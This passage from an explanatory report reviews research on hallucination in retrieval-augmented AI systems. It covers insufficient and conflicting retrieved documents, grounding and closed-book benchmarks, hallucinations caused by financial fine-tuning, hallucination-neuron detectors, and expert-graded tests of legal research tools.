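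Filtering by diagnosis worked better. When the researchers kept only reports whose conditions overlapped enough with the patient's, the average number of unsupported findings in the retrieved text fell from 2.18 to 0.84, with no loss of useful findings. But the filter used the correct diagnosis, which a real system would not have.

The experiment used only 100 X-rays from 27 patients. LLaVA-1.5 is a general-purpose model from 2023, and a newer or specialised model may copy less. The search problem does not depend on the model that writes the report, though a larger pool would probably contain better matches.

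### Passages on the topic that do not contain the answer

A passage can be on the right topic and still not answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, while one that explains that a mistyped address can cause error 404 is relevant but insufficient.

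*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. That answer need not be true, so sufficiency can be judged without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

Retrieval made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but some were guesses. The table gives results for the 115 cases with human labels, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

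| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Even when the documents contained the answer, most of these models got more than one question in ten wrong, so better search alone would not have eliminated their errors. The difference between sufficient and insufficient context is harder to interpret, because Joren and colleagues sorted existing cases instead of changing the documents for each question, and questions with insufficient documents may be harder. A comparison from Rashtchian and Juan has the same problem. They report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents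 and 66.1% with insufficient ones, but the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the search returned insufficient documents.

A system could abstain whenever its documents are insufficient, but this would discard many correct answers. On three larger question sets, the leading models were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the documents supplied one missing step or the question had only two possible answers. Training a model to abstain is also difficult. The team trained the small model Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to some questions with insufficient context. On questions that require several steps, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its hallucinations rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

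### Documents that contradict the model's training

A document can also be sufficient to answer the question but wrong. If the model learned the right answer in training, it could in principle detect the conflict and warn the user.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) do this. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A model then wrote a document supporting a wrong answer to each question. Given these documents, the five models chose the wrong answer in most cases. Across this test and two older question sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

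Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, and chat products often hide the reasoning from users. In a second experiment, the models had to use the documents for realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to question. Models, not experts, had rated the documents' plausibility.

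Instructions can help a model answer correctly when a retrieved passage is wrong. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with passages that they had altered, for example by swapping a name or changing a date. The model answered 63.0% correctly, and 73.5% when told to override passages that conflict with established facts. Accuracy reached 78.1% when the model first wrote down the passage's answer and its own, identified the claim on which they differed, and then decided. Nearly all the improvement came from swapped names and logical contradictions, and the instruction made little difference when the researchers had changed a date or added distracting text.

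Without any passages, the model answered only 44.7% of these questions correctly, so even the altered passages contained useful information. But it got 15.0% right in a worst-case test where the passages asserted common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

A model can correct a retrieved document only if it has learned about the subject in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests a method for weighing the document against the model's learned knowledge. It reports gains for names, years and places, but no setting that kept the risk of error low for drug dosages. Without documents, the models were wrong on 56–58% of the dosage questions they answered. This seriously limits the model's use as a safeguard, because people often add retrieval for subjects the model has learned too little about.

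### Documents that disagree with one another

A search can also return both a right and a wrong document. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents that give opposite answers to health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. They gave each model no document, one of the two, or both in either order. Meditron3-8B in the table below is a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B.

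| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Correct document | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Incorrect document | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Both, correct one first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

These percentages are the share of correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13.4 percentage points when the incorrect document came first, although the evidence was otherwise identical. A RAG system usually puts the passage that best matches the question first, and that passage may not be the most accurate. Order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B, so this weakness varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with a correct document than with none, perhaps because the documents are long, averaging 2,347 words.

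The setup probably exaggerates the harm. Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer only "yes" or "no" based on the documents, so they could not point out a disagreement or reject a source. The correct answer was also "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model could get that score by always saying "no".

### Which component matters most

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, examined whether a developer with a limited budget should improve the search, the ranking or the model. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the Korean government about tax and other economic law. They tested all 12 combinations of three search methods (keywords, embeddings and a mix), two rerankers (one general, one trained on legal questions) and two models (GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5). In each, the search found 200 candidate passages and the reranker passed the best 20 to the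 model. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the government expert's reply twice, swapping the order the second time, and the result counted as inconclusive if the verdicts differed.

Retrieval helped only a little. GPT-4o matched the expert's conclusion and reasoning on 10.4% of questions without retrieval and on 12.5–13.8% with it, while its share of incorrect answers fell from 48.5% to 41–43%. EXAONE's incorrect answers fell much further, from 58.6% to 24–28%, but its inconclusive results rose from 31.9% to over 60%, so much of that apparent improvement may come from the judge's inconsistency.

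Kim and Lee conclude that ranking mattered most. In eight of the 12 configurations, the model was significantly less likely to give an incorrect answer when the relevant laws appeared near the top of the list. However, this result comes from comparing different questions within the same configuration, and a simple question may make it easier both to rank the relevant laws highly and to answer correctly. When they replaced the general reranker with the legal one, the share of correct answers changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and it fell in three of six comparisons.

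They also argue that finding more relevant laws can make answers worse because the model receives too much text. The evidence for this is weak. Correct answers became significantly less likely in only two configurations, and the model received 20 passages in every configuration, regardless of how many relevant laws were among the 200 candidates.

The search looks like a bigger problem. For 52–56% of the questions, the 200 candidates included none of the laws the expert had cited, often because citizens describe their situation in everyday words that do not appear in the law. Yet the judge attributed only about 27% of GPT-4o's errors to retrieval and most of the rest to misinterpretation. It did not see the retrieved passages, so it could not tell what information the model had been given.

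Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used retrieval to check answers rather than write them. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines without any documents. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared each with five retrieved passages. If GPT-4.1-mini judged that the passages contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer. The researchers checked the same initial answers with four retrieval setups and repeated everything three times. They reviewed every claim flagged in the first round of checks, and a physician confirmed which were hallucinations.

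| Passages searched | Claims flagged | Flagged claims that were hallucinations | Distinct hallucinations caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages from the right section | 154 | 50.6% | 47 |

Small passages from the right section worked best, but that was the section the researchers had used to write the question. A doctor with a new question may not know where to look. The count of 59 hallucinations also includes only those that at least one setup caught.

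The reliability of the checking model mattered more than the choice of passages. Of the 606 claims it flagged, 235 agreed with the guidelines and were flagged by mistake. A single run caught 36–41% of the 59 hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71–80%, a much larger difference than between any two setups. False alarms also introduced errors, because GPT-5.4 sometimes rewrote a correct claim into an incorrect one. Of the 49 known errors left in the final answers, 17 came from the corrections.

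Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error. This figure excludes errors that the checker didn't flag. The physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts, and the results suggested that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

### From the effect of bad documents to an overall error rate

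Experiments that give a model the same questions with different documents are strong evidence that good documents reduce errors and bad ones can add them. They cannot show how often a system in use retrieves bad documents, because the researchers choose what the model receives.

Measurements of ordinary searches vary widely. The Korean search missed every cited law for more than half of the questions. In the work on sufficient context, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of questions in a set that requires several steps, but for only about 23% in a set with hand-picked web pages. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches retrieve contradictory evidence for 25% of general-knowledge questions, even when the question is unambiguous. These figures may not hold for a hospital's guidelines or a law firm's contracts. Experiments with fixed documents also leave out the repeat searches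 of the agentic systems that Mishra and colleagues describe.

The frequency of failed searches can even determine which model is safer. If s is the share of questions with sufficient context, then:

overall error rate = s × (error rate with sufficient context) + (1 − s) × (error rate with insufficient context)

On the 115 labelled cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 3.2% of the time with sufficient context and 36.5% without it, compared with 12.7% and 15.4% for GPT-4o. If the search retrieves sufficient context for 90% of questions, the overall error rate would be about 6.5% for Claude and 13% for GPT-4o. If it does so for only half, Claude's rate would rise to about 20% and GPT-4o's to only about 14%. The samples are small and both models are old, but the same calculation applies to any system. A developer choosing between two models therefore has to measure how often the search succeeds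 on users' actual questions.

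## Automatically scored benchmarks across domains

The experiments on cancer questions, chest X-rays and Korean tax law each used different questions and a different definition of an error, so their rates cannot show whether models hallucinate more in one field than in another. A fairer comparison puts material from several fields into one benchmark and scores every answer by the same method, using an LLM judge or a smaller program.

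These benchmarks reveal large differences between models. They do not establish an order of domains from safest to riskiest.

### Benchmarks that supply the document

Two well-known leaderboards give the model a document and check whether the document supports the model's output. The model always has the right text, so the scores cover only the generation step of the RAG pipeline.

Vectara runs a hallucination leaderboard. It also sells RAG software and tools that detect and correct hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The current version of the leaderboard dates from November 2025 and uses 7,731 private articles in ten categories: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. A model must summarise each article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the passage and making no inferences. HHEM, a detection model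 that is one of Vectara's own products, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The result is an answer-level rate, so it does not show how many claims in a summary are wrong or how much the errors matter. It also leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise. If a model declines 100 of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 45 of the 900 summaries it writes, its rate is 5%. A model could improve its rate by declining the hardest articles, which is why Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

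Google researchers built the other leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, from requests that people wrote for it. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe 1,719 prompts, about half of them private. Each contains a document from the web, a request, and an instruction to rely on that document alone. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with some as long as 32,000, and cover fields including finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. One prompt contains a study of pregnancies in women over 40 and a request for the outcomes across three kinds of complication.

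Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A question about which of two conflicting clauses prevails, for example, would probably have been excluded. The legal and medical prompts therefore test whether a model can keep to a legal or medical document, which is only part of what a lawyer or doctor needs.

LLM judges first check whether every claim that needs support has it, and a single ungrounded claim fails the whole response. They also check whether the response addresses the request, because a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the answer that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails because it is grounded but doesn't explain the fall.

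The final score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the judges. Subtracting it from 100 can overstate the hallucination rate, because grounded responses also fail if they are evasive. If 74% of a model's responses pass both checks, 6% are grounded but evasive, and 20% contain an ungrounded claim, subtracting gives 26%, but the hallucination rate is 20%.

The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), kept the prompts but replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, whose verdicts matched human ratings on 76% and 72% of 320 test responses, respectively. Changing the judges can change a model's score even if its responses stay the same, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

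In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the 15 models, at 74.2%, but still failed on about a quarter of the prompts. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%.

Vectara's launch results from the month before were quite different. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Models that reason before they answer may add inferences that the instructions forbid, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. All of these models are now about a year old, and their results are weak evidence of how their successors perform.

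### What the subject of a document adds

Vectara reports consistent average differences between its ten categories, although individual models vary. It also reports higher hallucination rates for longer articles and for more complex ones. Its example of a simple text is a news article about panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a manual explaining which pins on a processor control how it starts up.

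A difference in hallucination rates between subjects may be due to the length and complexity of the documents. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of summaries of simple articles and 15% of summaries of complex ones, whatever the subject. If 80% of the legal articles are complex and only 20% of the sports articles are, the model's rate will be 13% for law and 7% for sport. Law looks almost twice as risky, even though the subject has no effect. A lawyer who works with long, complex documents still faces the higher rate, but it would be wrong to assume the same rate for a short, simple legal letter.

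Cheng and colleagues give FACTS Grounding scores only for the benchmark as a whole. Even if they broke the scores down by field, small differences would mean little. If the prompts were split evenly across five fields, each field would have about 344, and a score near 70% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

### Benchmarks without documents

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is closed-book. It measures correctness, and whether a model abstains when it does not know the answer.

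*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A GPT-5 agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was difficult, so error rates should be much higher than on everyday questions.

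Under the instructions, the model must give only a short answer, and admitting it does not know is better than getting the answer wrong. A grading model then sorts the responses into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

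With C, P, I and A as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are:

hallucination rate = I / (P + I + A)

net score = 100 × (C − I) / (C + P + I + A)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues' scheme uses for a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. No model abstained on more than 58% of the questions.

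The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those to which it gave a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, keeps this definition. The rate is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are false.

A model with 67% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 72.6% failed to get 33% of the questions right and gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of those. It therefore answered about 24% of all the questions wrongly (0.33 × 0.726 ≈ 0.24), and it abstained or was partially correct on the remaining 9%.

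The table below adds three real models. The last two columns and Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from published figures. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 67% | 72.6% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
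| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it abstained on most of the questions it could not answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. The last column is more useful to someone who reads only the answers a model gives, and the hallucination rate is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model to abstain.

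Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between them, 12%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate is still well above the lowest on the leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon's 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model with a low rate seldom guesses, but it may also know very little.

Progress has been fast. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Version 1.1, from October 2026, made the benchmark harder by removing questions that most models could already answer. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to a newer grading model in August, which changed most models' scores on its overall index by less than a point.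 Neither change could explain an increase from 4.8 to 67.

AA-Omniscience involves no retrieval, but a model that guesses on this benchmark may also guess when a search fails in a RAG system. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge of a field to search it well. For example, it has to recognise an acronym before it can look for the right thing. They suggest that cautious models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit systems with search tools, because these models can tell when to look something up.

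### Whether the order of domains stays the same

AA-Omniscience publishes results by domain as a heat map, which can help readers choose a model for a domain such as law but can't show which domain is hardest or riskiest. Artificial Analysis normalises the scores within each domain, so the best model in each is green and the worst is red. If the best net score were 70 in health and 30 in law, both would appear in the same green.

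It does show that the best model varies by field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A firm that picks a model by its overall score may therefore miss a better one for its own work. The firm can't rely on the public questions to find that model, because Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of the original set and warn that this is too few for reliable results by domain.

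The benchmarks do not share a common ranking of domains. Vectara compares average rates between subjects, Artificial Analysis compares models within each subject, and Cheng and colleagues do neither. The categories also differ, since Vectara separates finance, stocks and business, while AA-Omniscience has a single business domain. Even where the labels match, the tasks differ, and summarising a medical article can fail for different reasons than recalling an obscure medical fact. Claims that hallucination is worst in law, or in medicine, need a study that holds the task, document length and difficulty constant, which none of these benchmarks does.

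Models also rank differently depending on the task. The FACTS suite tests the same models with a supplied document, with no documents, and with a web search tool. The figures are the percentage of responses that the judges accepted.

| Model, December 2025 | Document supplied | Closed-book | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
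| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro was far better than its predecessor at recalling facts and at searching, but somewhat worse at keeping to a document. The model o3 scored close to GPT-5 on the closed-book and search questions, but about half as much as GPT-5 when it had to stay within a document. The columns show that a model's rank on one task poorly predicts its rank on another. Because each column uses different questions, comparing a model's scores across columns does not show how much retrieval helped.

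The search test comes closest to RAG in practice. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine and 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps. One asks for the month in which the European Medicines Agency gave a certain status to a drug identified only by a database number. As with AA-Omniscience, the model with the most correct answers did not have the fewest wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, abstained on 4.4% and got 11.8% wrong, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered 65.0% correctly, abstained on 26.9% and got 8.1% wrong.

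Newer benchmarks use more realistic professional work but are no better suited to ranking domains. GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis runs, covers ten professional domains with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents. A response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, so it can fail because of an omission as well as a hallucination. Each domain also has only about ten tasks. If a model fails three of ten, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

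Other new benchmarks cover a single profession and differ in how they score hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A medical benchmark, MLCR-AA, requires an answer to be complete and to contain no claim that contradicts the patient's record. A model could therefore lose all credit for an unsupported claim on the legal test but none on the medical one, so a difference between the two scores would be weak evidence of how error rates differ between law and medicine.

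### Financial figures and the effect of training

Hallucination rates can vary a lot even within one domain, such as finance. Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on text from a particular field, to try to make it more reliable there. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open model.

The study compared a model with two fine-tuned versions of it. One was fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and the other was also given 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 exercises in financial calculation. All three summarised 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports to the US regulator. Some texts contained no absolute figures, so a good summary of them would contain none either.

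The main measure was the share of summaries with an invented amount of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion". Li and Liu also counted invented figures without a currency and vaguer claims, such as a statement that a company "maintained stable debt levels" when the text did not mention its debts.

| Version | Invented amounts of money | Other invented figures | Vague claims about quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
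| Fine-tuned on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The original model invented an amount of money in 5.4% of its summaries. The version with the most training did so in 90.8%, according to the paper's results, though the abstract gives 98%. For texts without absolute figures, the original model invented amounts in 0.8% of cases and the fine-tuned versions in 90–100%.

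The fine-tuned models often reused the same figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million". Some stock phrases appeared in more than a third of the summaries of unrelated texts. Li and Liu conclude that the models had learned what a financial summary usually looks like and filled in the expected numbers whether or not the source contained any. This fits the account of language models as generators of likely text, since a summary of a company's results is very likely to include a revenue figure.

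The third version had also received more training, which might have explained its higher rate. To test this, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, 26.2 percentage points below the version whose 3,500 examples included questions and calculations. Li and Liu attribute the difference to the type of training data. However, the model trained only on financial writing often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything, so the 26.2-point difference probably overstates the effect.

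The evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the examples of financial writing were synthetic. Larger models, or training examples that show when to leave a number out, could produce a different result. But the increase from 5.4% to 82.5% is large enough to justify testing a "financial" model and a general one on the same documents before assuming the financial one is safer. The problem may not be limited to finance, because a model that learns the standard form of a medical report might fill in standard findings.

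According to *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), an earlier benchmark, FinanceBench, also showed that hallucinations in finance are often plausible but incorrect figures. FinanceBench is a 2023 set of questions about listed companies. The models tested on it are long out of date, and Artificial Analysis does not list it among its current evaluations, so its scores are only of historical interest.

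### Signs of hallucination inside the model

Earlier research identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the units in one part of the network, whose activity predicts whether a model's answer to a general-knowledge question will be wrong. If hallucinations in every field involved the same neurons, developers could train a detector on general questions and use it in law or finance. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether such detectors work in other fields.

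The study used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. For each model and area, it recorded neuron activity as the model processed each question, then trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the answer would be wrong. It then tested every classifier on all six areas.

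AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Detectors averaged 0.783 in the area they were trained on but only 0.563 in the other areas, which is little better than guessing.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature and involves different neurons in different domains. Detectors trained in one domain clearly fail to transfer to others, but the reason is less clear because the six domains also use different tasks. The model has to choose the holding that matches a case in the legal questions, label a sentence's tone as positive or negative in the financial ones, and decide whether a program has a security flaw in the code ones. A detector trained on trivia could fail on the financial questions because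 they involve labelling a sentence instead of recalling a fact, and many researchers would not call a wrong label a hallucination.

Two other results weaken the conclusion. On code, the detectors averaged only 0.585 even when they had been trained on code, and a third of the cross-domain comparisons involve code, which lowers the cross-domain average. Also, when the researchers retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only about 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. Two detectors can therefore rely on different neurons even when their domain is the same.

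Asking the same type of question in every field would separate the effect of the domain from that of the task. Whichever is responsible, a detector that performs well on general questions may be close to useless on those of a hospital or law firm. The only way to find out is to test it on answers from that field that someone has already checked.

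## Expert-graded tests of legal research tools

Measuring how often a legal research tool hallucinates usually takes someone with legal training, because the grader has to judge whether a source has legal force as well as whether its words match the answer. In the best-known test of this kind, tools marketed as a remedy for hallucination gave false or misgrounded answers to 17–33% of the questions. The tools date from spring 2024, but the figures are still quoted, for example in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026). Later tests cover newer products but measure other things, so they do not show whether these rates have risen or fallen.

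### How the 2024 test worked

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' RAG products. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search cases, statutes and regulations. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only articles that Thomson Reuters' own lawyers have written about legal practice. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

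The researchers preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, putting their questions on record before collecting the answers. This prevented them from choosing questions they already knew the tools would get wrong. They had tried only one question beforehand, and later reworded a few to draw out a factual answer. Leaving out the reworded questions barely changed the results. The 202 questions fall into four categories.

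| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or time | 70 | Whether disability law in one group of states makes employers accommodate an employee's trouble commuting |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
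| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case |

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer as incorrect if it contained any false information, and as correct if it was true and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. They called a correct answer grounded if its cited sources supported its main claims, and misgrounded if they did not. An answer is "accurate" if it is correct and grounded, and "hallucinated" if it is incorrect or misgrounded. "Incomplete" answers are refusals and correct answers that cite nothing for their main claims. The resulting rates are percentages of answers, not of individual claims.

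Three people did the grading, and a fourth independently regraded 48 answers. The fourth grader reached the same outcome for 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.77, which implies that graders would have agreed by chance a little over a third of the time. This level of agreement is good for such difficult material, but graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few percentage points between two tools means little.

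### Results from spring 2024

The researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and on the Westlaw tool in late May. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | 95% confidence interval for hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
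| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 12–23% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 27–40% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 12–23% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave usable answers to far fewer of them. Nearly half of its full answers with sources were wrong or cited sources that did not support them, which made such answers about as unreliable as those from the Westlaw tool.

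The last column excludes refusals and correct answers without citations, so the shares would be lower for a reader who accepts uncited answers. In their own comparison of direct responses, Magesh and colleagues similarly found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated significantly less often than the other two tools, whose responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words excluding refusals, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more claims, so it has more chances to include a false one. If Westlaw hallucinated at the same constant rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of its answers would contain a hallucination. The actual share was about 44%, so length probably explains some, but not all, of the difference.

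Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions about a particular jurisdiction or time, but they were also high for general research. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, a type that had misled many of the systems in Das and colleagues' study of the GDPR. For example, Lexis+ AI corrected a question that relied on an outdated time limit for certain lawsuits and cited the amended statute. However, the grading was more generous for false-premise questions, because only on these did a refusal count as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

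All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall. This is weak evidence of how much retrieval helps, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to "hedge unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer. The tools may also use models other than GPT-4, although Westlaw's appears to be built on it.

The researchers made the questions hard on purpose, to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday use, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The products have also changed. Lexis+ AI's answers changed during the study, and LexisNexis released a "second generation" of the tool soon afterwards. The results are therefore good evidence that RAG did not eliminate hallucinations in 2024, but they do not show how reliable either company's products are now.

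### How a real source can lead to the wrong law

The tools had access to real legal documents, and most of their documented errors came from choosing the wrong ones or misreading them. The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved and recorded one or more likely causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
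| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source does not apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's hallucinations most often involved a poor search. The Westlaw tool often found helpful documents but misread them, so better search would probably have helped it less. These explanations are judgments rather than measurements, because the tools did not show which passages reached the model.

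In answering the question about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI made errors in both search and writing. It attributed *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from 2010, to Wilgarten. The decision probably looked like a close match because it contains the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name is William Luther. Lexis+ AI then contradicted its own attribution by writing that the plaintiff was appealing a decision by a Judge Ellis. A Judge Brinkema actually wrote the opinion. The case was not notable either, since the opinion was unpublished and almost nobody had cited it.

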